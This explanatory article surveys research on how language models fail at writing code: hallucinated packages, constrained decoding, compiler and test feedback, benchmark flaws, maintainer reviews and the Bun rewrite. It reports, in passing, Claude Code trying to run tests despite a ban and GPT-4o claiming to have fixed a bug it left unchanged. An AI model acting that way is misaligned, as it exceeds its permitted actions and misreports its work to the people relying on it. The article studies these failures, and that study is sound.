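The results in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) are even further from the 78% estimate. A lint check is a small program that searches other code for a particular mistake, and writing one for Android requires a specialised library. Only 24.6% of the checks written by Kimi K2.7 Code, a 2026 open-weight model, compiled on the first attempt, compared with 55% to 63% for the Claude and Gemini models in the study.

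The table compares these results as shares of failed programs. It leaves out placeholders and failures that the studies didn't assign to a stage.

| Task | Models | Failed to compile or crashed | Ran but gave a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (Voronkova and colleagues) | Five small models, 2023–2024 | 22% | 78% |
| Industrial controllers (*Compilation Is Not Correctness*) | Five models, GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 | 41% | 59% |
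| Java unit tests (Shi and colleagues) | Four models, including GPT-5.4 | 78% | 22% |
| Android lint checks (*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*) | Kimi K2.7 Code | At least 87% | At most 13% |

The oldest models have the highest share of logic errors, even though we might expect that share to rise as models improve. This is probably because they were tested on short Python problems, which need few libraries. A misspelt name in a branch that no test reaches also goes unnoticed in Python, while a Java compiler would reject the whole file. The expected rise can still occur within a single task. On the C++ contest problems, gpt-oss-120b made so few compile errors that most of its remaining failures were probably of other kinds, but Nogueira and colleagues didn't count wrong answers, so their study can't confirm this.

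All of these figures record the stage at which a program stopped, so an early fault can hide a later one. Of the programs in the contest study that were missing an import, 80% had it after up to two rounds of feedback, but only 12% passed all the tests. The repair may have introduced some of the remaining faults, but most were probably there from the start, so a count of first failures understates how common logic errors are.

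### Functions and packages that do not exist

In the Android study, the most common compile error was a call to part of the library that doesn't exist. The problem was worse in weaker models but also occurred in stronger ones. Models make this mistake because library names follow patterns. If a library has functions called `getName` and `getType`, then `getParent` is a likely name even if it doesn't exist. The training text contains a popular library's real names thousands of times, but for a specialised library the model relies more on the pattern.

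Libraries that have changed recently should cause similar trouble, because most of the training text describes the old version. For years, Python programmers added rows to tables with the pandas library's `append` method. Version 2.0 removed it in 2023, so code that follows the older examples now crashes. In a compiled language, calling a removed method would stop the program from compiling. None of these studies measures how often models make this mistake.

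A model can also invent a whole package, a library that programmers download from a public registry. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked every package they named against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist at the time. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. These rates are for first attempts, made without a search tool or a chance to try installing the packages.

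Spracklen and colleagues' earlier study, which Churilov repeated, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones from 2023 and 2024. The best commercial models have therefore hardly improved on this measure. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new study, has caught up with them at 4.8%. Smaller models that run on a programmer's own computer still seem to do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 21.7% of 823 package names from such models as suspect, but only half of those (about 11% of the total) were missing from the Python registry. The others existed but were flagged, often because their names resembled that of a better-known project.

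These checks are easy to get wrong. Churilov's first versions reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because many Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another, and the method counted correct import names as invented.

An invented package name is usually harmless to a coding agent that can run commands, since the installation fails and the agent can look for the right name. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has done so, the installation succeeds and may run the attacker's code. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models produced, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations seem rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one with malware.

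## How does feedback from compilers and test runs help?

A program's first failure matters little if a check catches the fault and the model can act on the result. The check is usually a compiler or a set of tests. Developers can run it while the model chooses each token, after the model has written a batch of programs, between an agent's edits, or during training, and the timing determines what the model can do about a failure.

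### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding removes any token that can't lead to a valid program before the software adds it to the text. Suppose a model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type rules, and has reached this point:

```
function count(xs: number[]): number {
  return xs.
```

Say the model gives `size` a probability of 0.5, `length` 0.4 and all other tokens 0.1 between them. A prefix checker, which decides whether unfinished code can still become a valid program, rejects `size`, because TypeScript arrays have a `length` but nothing called `size`. The software then draws from the remaining tokens. Each allowed token t has the new probability

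P′(t) = P(t) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

If all the other tokens are valid, the probability of `length` rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The same check runs on every later token, so a completed program satisfies all the rules the checker enforces.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reported that enforcing types as well as grammar more than halved compile errors and consistently improved functional correctness. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues repeated the TypeScript experiment with the same six models and found that the constraints usually lowered functional correctness. On HumanEval, at the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, although the constraints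 raised this share for some weaker models.

The checker supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it rejects calls to functions defined later in the file, which TypeScript allows. When the model is about to write such a call, the checker forces it into an unlikely continuation, and the model may then produce rambling text until it runs out of time or tokens. Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation with grammar checkers of varying completeness. A complete checker raised functional correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion weights and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion, while incomplete checkers lowered it by up to 97% relative to the complete one. Constraints are therefore most useful for small models and for languages simple enough to check exactly.

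*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) points out two further drawbacks. The model gets no explanation of why a token was rejected and can't change an earlier line, even if the mistake is there. The method also needs control over how each token is chosen, and companies that sell access to closed models don't provide that control.

### Generating many programs and choosing one

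Sampling and filtering checks finished programs without changing how the model generates them. The developer draws several candidates with some randomness, runs them all on the tests and keeps one that passes. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, generated millions of programs and discarded those that failed.

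How well this works depends on the tests. Suppose a fraction p of the candidates are correct, all of these pass, and each wrong program passes with probability f. The expected share of passing programs that are correct is then about

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If each generated program has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1) and one in twenty wrong programs passes the tests, a program that passes is correct about 69% of the time. If half the wrong programs pass, this falls to 18%. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but it doesn't change these percentages.

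If there are no tests, the model can write some. CodeT has the model generate both programs and tests, runs the programs on the tests, and favours programs that pass many tests and agree with other candidates. This assumes that correct programs agree with each other more than incorrect ones do, so it fails when most candidates share the same misunderstanding.

Another possibility is that the model contains some information about whether its code is correct, even if its output probabilities don't show it. In December 2025, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and put each into a prompt that ended just before the model would judge it. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token, which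 is the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Subtracting one program's hidden state from the other's gave a difference for each pair. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the direction v along which these differences varied most. A new program with hidden state h receives the score

score = v · h

The score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score means the program looks more correct. The researchers used separate examples to pick the most accurate layer.

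The score was tested on choosing the one correct program from four. On 367 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Asking the model about its confidence identified the correct program 41% of the time at best. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time, far worse than guessing. On HumanEval, the score was right 41% to 61% of the time.

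The correct choice, however, was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the wrong ones all came from other language models. A score based on the style of reference solutions would therefore do well without measuring correctness. The log-probability results suggest that the two styles do differ, since the models assigned much lower log-probabilities to the reference solutions.

Ranking a model's own programs avoids this problem, but the gains were smaller. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the score ranked them. On HumanEval, Mistral's top-ranked program was correct on 41.3% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for a single, less random attempt. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 85.1% either way. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder's top-ranked program was correct on 8.4% of tasks with the best version of the method, below the 11.4% for a single attempt. The larger gains that Ribeiro and colleagues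 emphasise come from counting a task as solved if any of the top few programs works. On HumanEval, at least one of Mistral's top five was correct on 64.5% of tasks, close to the 67.8% for all ten. So the score could help someone decide which programs to test first, but it isn't reliable enough to replace testing.

### Writing, running and editing

A coding agent can use the details of a failure, which filtering throws away. Suppose an agent has to write a Rust function that removes the first four characters of a log entry and reports whether they spell "warn". One full cycle might go like this:

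1. The agent writes the function and runs the compiler.

```
fn take_level(line: &mut String) -> bool {
    let level = &line[..4];
    line.drain(..4);
    level.eq_ignore_ascii_case("warn")
}
```

2. The compiler reports that it "cannot borrow `*line` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable", and marks the lines involved. The variable `level` only points to characters inside `line`, and the function deletes them before it has finished using them.
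3. The agent reads the message and changes the second line to `let level = line[..4].to_string();`, which makes a copy. The program now compiles.
4. The agent runs two tests. The function works on "WARN disk full" but crashes on "ok", which has only two characters.
5. The agent adds a line that returns false when the entry is too short. Both tests pass, and it stops.

The function still crashes on an entry that begins with "café". Rust counts string positions in bytes and "é" normally takes two, so cutting after the fourth byte splits the letter. Neither test contains an accented letter, so the agent gets no error that would prompt it to continue.

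Agents repairing bugs ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in the 7,745 public records that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined in *To Run or Not to Run*. The average ranged from 2 to almost 19 across combinations of agent and model. About 58% of the runs succeeded, and later runs succeeded more often than earlier ones.

A useful message helps locate the fault. A compiler error gives a line number, and a fuzzer, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, supplies the input that caused a crash. A bare "test failed" message helps much less. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) used one small model throughout and compared raw error output with versions rewritten as short explanations. Rewriting helped most when the original messages contained little information, and less on BigCodeBench, where they were already informative.

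### Checking a file before it is finished

Usually, the compiler checks a file only after the model has finished writing it. A mistake near the top can therefore affect hundreds of later lines and produce a long list of related errors. In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues introduced a way to run the ordinary Rust compiler while the model is still writing.

The compiler can't read half a file, so their program first turns the text into a complete one. They call this step sealing. If the model has reached `level.` in the last line of the faulty function above, the sealed version might be:

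```
fn take_level(line: &mut String) -> bool {
    let level = &line[..4];
    line.drain(..4);
    &level;
    hole()
}
```

Here `hole()` is a placeholder that fits where a value of any type is needed, so it can't cause a type error itself. The compiler reports the same conflict as before, because any continuation after `level.` would use characters the function has already deleted. The software maps the message back to the unfinished text and sends both to the model, which starts again. Generation continues while each check runs, so a rejection may arrive a few tokens late.

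The checker is meant never to reject a file that could still be completed correctly, since a false alarm would make the model abandon good code. It therefore ignores errors that later text might resolve, such as a call to a function not yet defined, and so misses some errors until the file is complete. The team used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that their method never raises false alarms in a small Rust-like language, but they offer only informal arguments for full Rust. The sealing program has about 5,000 lines, compared with roughly 600,000 for the part of the Rust compiler that it reuses.

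The study tested seven models under three conditions: no compiler feedback, feedback on finished files, and feedback both during generation and on finished files. The first task was to translate C libraries into Rust, using the 20 hardest of 100 projects in an existing benchmark. The second was to write 30 small programs using Rust libraries that had recently changed. The models had up to 20 rounds of correction on the first task and up to 15 on the second.

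Without feedback, between 46% and 90% of the outputs failed to compile. The table gives the results for two of the strongest models.

| Model and task | Result | No feedback | Finished files only | During generation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | Failed to compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| | Passed the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | Failed to compile | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
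| | Passed the tests | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, translation | Failed to compile | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| | Passed the tests | 35.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, changed libraries | Failed to compile | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| | Passed the tests | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Averaged over all seven models and both tasks, the compile failure rate fell from 65.9% to 20.7% with ordinary feedback and to 13.1% with the new method. The share that passed the tests rose from about 26% to 60% and then to 63%. So most of the benefit came from letting the models see compiler errors. The new method often added very little for the strongest models. Each model made 60 attempts on the changed libraries, so Opus 4.8's rise from 85.0% to 86.7% was one more working program. Some other models gained more, such as Kimi K2.7 Code, which went from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation. In three of the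 fourteen combinations of model and task, the new method gave slightly worse test results than ordinary feedback.

The new method was also faster on average than ordinary feedback. It added 135 seconds per task compared with generation without feedback, while ordinary feedback added 233. The time savings came mainly from models that needed many corrections, while Opus 4.8 took about 2 seconds longer with the new method. In a separate measurement on files with errors, the new method reported the first error a median of 3 lines after it occurred, compared with 89 lines for a check at the end of the file.

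### How much does running the code add?

Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, with a very different result. They gave three agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, with tests that check the fixes. Each agent attempted every bug under several conditions, from unlimited test runs to a ban on running tests or project code. The agents could always read and edit files.

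For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, allowing unlimited test runs instead of banning them raised the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Of 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with unlimited runs and 16 only under the ban. This difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real gain of a few points. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the ban. When the researchers blocked the commands on half of the bugs, its success rate was 63%, compared with 67% with unlimited runs. Without test runs, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long, while Codex's token use and time changed much less.

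The third agent, OpenCode with the older Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, succeeded 10% of the time whether runs were banned or unlimited. It did best, at 15.5%, when told it was allowed one run. With unlimited runs, test output filled the limited amount of text it could take in, and it more often finished without producing a fix.

Feedback doubled the success rate in one study and made almost no difference in another, mainly, I think, because the models learned more from it in the first. A model can't work out from memory that a library changed last month, but it can learn this from the compiler error. The SWE-bench bugs are in well-known projects such as Django, and in more than half of their attempts the commercial agents made a single edit and never revised it. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training, although Lin and colleagues found too few identical patches for simple copying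 to explain the result. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, by contrast, chose tasks on which compile errors were common.

Other results fit this explanation. *AdaCoder* (2025) removed the debugging stage from a system for writing single functions, without changing the models. Performance fell by 9.6% on average, by 4.35% for GPT-4o and by 22.15% for the weaker DeepSeek-Coder 33B. A model can sometimes predict what running a short program would show. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes QualityFlow, in which a model works through Python programs step by step in place of the interpreter. On MBPP's simple problems, at least 98% of its predicted passes were right, and it recognised at least 98% of the programs that passed. Such prediction is unlikely to work as well for a large codebase, where the result may depend on files the model hasn't read.

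### Training on test results

Feedback during a task leaves the weights unchanged, so the next task starts from the same model. Reinforcement learning uses test results to change the weights. In its simplest form, the model writes a program y for a task x and receives the reward

R(y) = 1 if y passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise

Training then raises the expected reward by following the gradient

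∇J(θ) = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇ log P(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and b is a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. The formula raises the probability of programs that did better than the baseline and lowers the probability of those that did worse. If two of eight attempts pass, b is 0.25, so the passing programs get a weighting of +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. If all eight fail, every weighting is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

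This reward depends on what the program does when it runs, unlike the loss used in training on text, so a program with an error that makes the tests fail receives no reward. Over many tasks, the model learns to do things that tend to make programs pass, such as including the right imports or handling empty lists. For an agent, y includes its commands and edits, so training can also teach it when to run tests and how to respond to an error. But the reward doesn't identify the token that caused a failure, and a program with one wrong sign receives the same 0 as nonsense.

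Researchers first applied general-purpose algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO to code in this way, and the approach has since become common in training coding agents. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with it. The paper also warns that models write many of the tests used in training, so passing them is an unreliable measure of correctness. It adds a second model that scores an agent's work without running it and can distinguish between two failed attempts. The paper reports faster training and better results with this addition. The scoring model can also be wrong, and the agent then learns from incorrect scores.

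### Faults the checks can't detect

Feedback can help a model repair only the faults that a check detects. With compiler feedback during generation, 97.4% of Opus 4.8's translations compiled, but only 62.3% passed the tests. Most of the translations that failed the tests had compiled, so the compiler reported no errors to fix. Tests written by an agent can also miss faults. When the commercial agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment failed to fix a bug, their own checks had still passed in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and condition. More test runs would have helped with those bugs only if the agents had chosen different tests.

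An agent that always treats the item at the halfway position as the median might test the faulty median function from earlier by checking that it returns 3 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. The function returns 3 and the test passes, because both contain the same mistake.

One safeguard is to require evidence that a test can detect the reported bug. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model writes a test before any repair, and the test must fail on the existing code. The model gets up to five attempts, and if none produces a clean failure, the repair stage doesn't start. This rule would reject the test expecting 3, since the faulty function already passes it. But it would accept a test expecting 2, which is wrong but fails on the old code. The rule works best for repairing a known fault, because a new feature has no faulty version to fail on.

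Some checks detect nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a test runner can report success after finding no tests to run, so a misplaced file can produce what looks like a perfect result. Asking for a more rigorous technique may not help either. In *agentic testing*, the programmer Dan Luu reports that when he told agents to use particular testing methods, they mostly used them superficially. With formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, he found that they mostly proved irrelevant properties.

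These undetected faults matter more when an agent builds on its own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. Verified agent-written code was nearly as good a starting point as human code, so the main problem was mistakes the agents hadn't noticed. When asked to review code, the agents could barely tell correct work from incorrect.

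## If generated code passes its tests, does it work?

Passing tests is stronger evidence that a program works when the tests are thorough. In 2026, project maintainers rejected a large share of the AI-written fixes that had passed a standard benchmark, in some cases because the bug was still there. In May of that year, by contrast, models had an unusually large set of tests to check their work against when they translated a widely used program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days.

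### What maintainers accept

An open-source project's maintainers decide which proposed changes (called pull requests, or PRs) go into the official version. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened for unfair tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 95 of these problems in three Python projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

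The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It appears that 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed, which let METR check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers reviewed the fixes on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each fix or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

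METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, counting fixes that had failed the tests as rejected. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

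A rejected fix may still work. The maintainers could reject a fix because it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for instance if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the program is wrong, so the rejection rate overstates how much of the passing code is broken. But fixes that had bugs or didn't solve the problem were common enough that The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* singles them out. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many fixes that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly reduced those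 problems. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

METR also converted both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5's was 39 minutes based on the tests and 2 based on the maintainers' judgments. The benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so these values depend on extrapolation. They are better evidence that the tests overstate the horizon than of the size of the overstatement.

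The study doesn't show that models are unable to satisfy maintainers, because each model submitted one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise and resubmit. Better instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many of the quality complaints. The review was also artificial in ways that may have hurt the models, since maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR also told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

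The newest of the five models came out in September 2025, so the study doesn't show whether later ones have narrowed the gap. Over the period studied, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that gaps of this size close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. His argument holds only if performance by the maintainers' standard improves at a similar rate, and these data are too noisy to establish that.

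### Tests that accept wrong code

A test suite written before a bug was found often has no test for that bug. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers took 212 small changes from the histories of eight C projects and asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to reproduce each one from its description and the file concerned. The median bug fix was four lines long. The models had one attempt and received no compiler or test results. The researchers then ran each project's tests, and two of them independently compared every result with the human version and traced the generated code on relevant inputs. The table shows GPT-4o's results for the seven projects that have test suites.

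| Project | Changes attempted | Passed the test suite | Judged correct by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 75 | 56 of 56 | 10 |
| wolfSSL | 22 | 17 of 17 | 3 |
| Collections-C | 20 | 16 of 20 | 12 |
| jansson | 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 |
| libhl | 20 | 13 of 19 | 11 |
| Bison | 24 | 5 of 20 | 10 |
| packcc | 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 |

In total, 124 changes passed the tests and only 60 were correct, so at least 64 of the passing changes, or just over half, were wrong. For FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, all 56 tested changes passed, and at least 46 of them were wrong.

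Many of the original changes came without a new test, so the test suite could show only that nothing else had broken. GPT-4o sometimes returned the code unchanged, and unchanged code passes every test it passed before. In one of these cases, GPT-4o stated that it had fixed the bug.

These success rates are a poor guide to current coding agents, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop. The tests would be equally weak for any model. The manual judgements may also contain errors. For Bison, the researchers accepted 10 of GPT-4o's changes. Only 5 passed the test suite, and 4 of the 24 changes had no suite to run, so at least one accepted change had failed to compile or pass.

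SWE-bench is designed to reject fixes that do nothing. According to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, each problem has one group of tests that the original code fails and a correct fix should pass, and another that must keep passing. METR's maintainers still found fixes that passed both groups without solving the problem. Passing tests that the old code failed shows that a fix changed something relevant, but those tests may cover only one of several situations in which the bug appears.

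Tests are most likely to miss faults that the test writer didn't think of. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reviews earlier classifications of model-written bugs, which include misread tasks, missing corner cases and invented names. Of these, only invented names usually show up as soon as the program is compiled or run.

Ordinary tests also miss many security faults, because they use the inputs of a well-behaved user. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test. Static analysers, which search code for known weaknesses without running it, flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs. One analyser, Semgrep, did better on web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, flagging 32.4% of those the researchers could exploit. The analysers also raised false alarms,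 since 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged counted as safe.

### Tests that reject correct code

One task in Chong and colleagues' study shows how a test can be unfair. The description asked for a function that returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if the input isn't the right kind of object. The original human-written function returned −1 in that case. All three models followed the description and returned 0. Their functions failed to compile for other reasons, but a test based on the human version would have rejected even a function that followed the description perfectly.

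OpenAI cited this kind of fault in its case against SWE-bench Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons as badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report on the audit, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

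That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any faults in the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In METR's check, the tests rejected a valid fix for only 1 of 27 problems. These results are easier to reconcile because OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, where unfair tests should be concentrated. METR's sample was small and not random.

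*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) has a checklist of warning signs for such tests. The signs include tests that require the exact wording of an error message found only in the official fix, tests that require an approach the problem description never mentions, and descriptions that make no sense without a screenshot the model can't read.

Unfair tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires an exact error message that the description doesn't give, a model working from the description alone will probably fail, even if its code otherwise solves the problem, while a model that remembers the published fix can reproduce the message. A higher score may therefore partly reflect memory, and someone using the benchmark to choose between two versions of an agent could pick the one that is worse at programming.

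### When agents extend their own programs

A working program can still be hard to change. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that programs that pass all their tests still differ greatly from model to model in length, complexity and the number of likely maintenance problems. These differences could lead to errors later if an agent has to build on its own code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch for the first specification. It then receives a new specification and has to extend its own code without any record of its earlier reasoning. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searching by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally three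 more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules into every function at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, and the agents never see the tests. None of the 15 models passed all the tests for any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. The best score on an earlier version of the benchmark, with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, was similar at 17.2%, according to TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*.

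This standard is strict because one failed test fails the checkpoint, and tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The table therefore includes two more lenient scores, one that ignores tests from earlier checkpoints and one that counts only behaviour that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

| Model | All tests | Without earlier tests | Core behaviour only | Erosion |
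|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |

The programs usually did most of what the specification spelled out and failed on cases it left the agent to work out.

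The last column measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complex. Orlanski and colleagues give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

A function's mass is its cyclomatic complexity (CC) times the square root of its lines of source code (SLOC). CC is the number of independent routes through the function, which grows with every `if` and loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the four small ones have a combined mass of 4 × (4 × 5) = 80, so erosion is 160/240, or about 0.67. This is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average for 473 human-written Python projects was 0.34.

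Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pieces of code. A second measure, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, rose in 75.5% of attempts. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as per saved change in the human projects. This comparison favors the human programmers, because a checkpoint always adds a feature, while many saved changes in an established project are small.

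The share of attempts that passed the core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Messy code may have made later work harder, but the last specifications may also be harder in themselves. The results can't separate these explanations because no comparison group of agents received clean code at each stage.

An experiment with prompts gives some reason to doubt that untidy code causes the failures. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but it then passed every test at only 18 checkpoints instead of 29. GPT 5.3 Codex's code also became much tidier, and its strict score stayed the same. Over three to eight checkpoints, tidier code didn't lead to more correct code. Untidiness may take longer to cause failures, or these measures may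 not capture the kind of untidiness that causes them.

Like *SlopCodeBench*, the EvoClaw benchmark, which Orlanski and colleagues cite, found a decline. It chains an agent's work through 98 milestones drawn from real projects, and reported pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

### Translating Bun into Rust

Models seem far from reliable at building small programs from short specifications, but the largest known success involved a much larger program. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, started it in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is writing about his employer's product.

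Sumner wanted to get rid of a class of memory errors. A Zig programmer must decide when to release each piece of memory, and Bun kept crashing because it used memory after releasing it or released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Sumner estimated a small team would need a year for the rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* suggests such estimates are usually too low, since the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

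The work began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a guide for expressing Zig's patterns in Rust. Other copies of Claude then checked every data structure in the program to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, and Sumner read the results. He also chose to keep the old program's structure, so that the Rust code would look like a direct translation and reviewers could compare the two.

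After a trial on three files, 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked through all 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The system produced about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, but none of the code worked when it finished.

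Sumner used the compiler's error messages as a to-do list. After Claude had divided the program into about 100 parts, the compiler reported around 16,000 errors, which the same teams worked through part by part. The next goal was to get the program to start, then to get individual commands working, and then to pass the test suite. The tests make about a million checks and were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. All tests passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor on 14 May 2026, 11 days after the work began, and Sumner merged the new version.

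Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that rewriting Bun from Zig to Rust produced 780,000 lines of Rust and cost $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of Zig.

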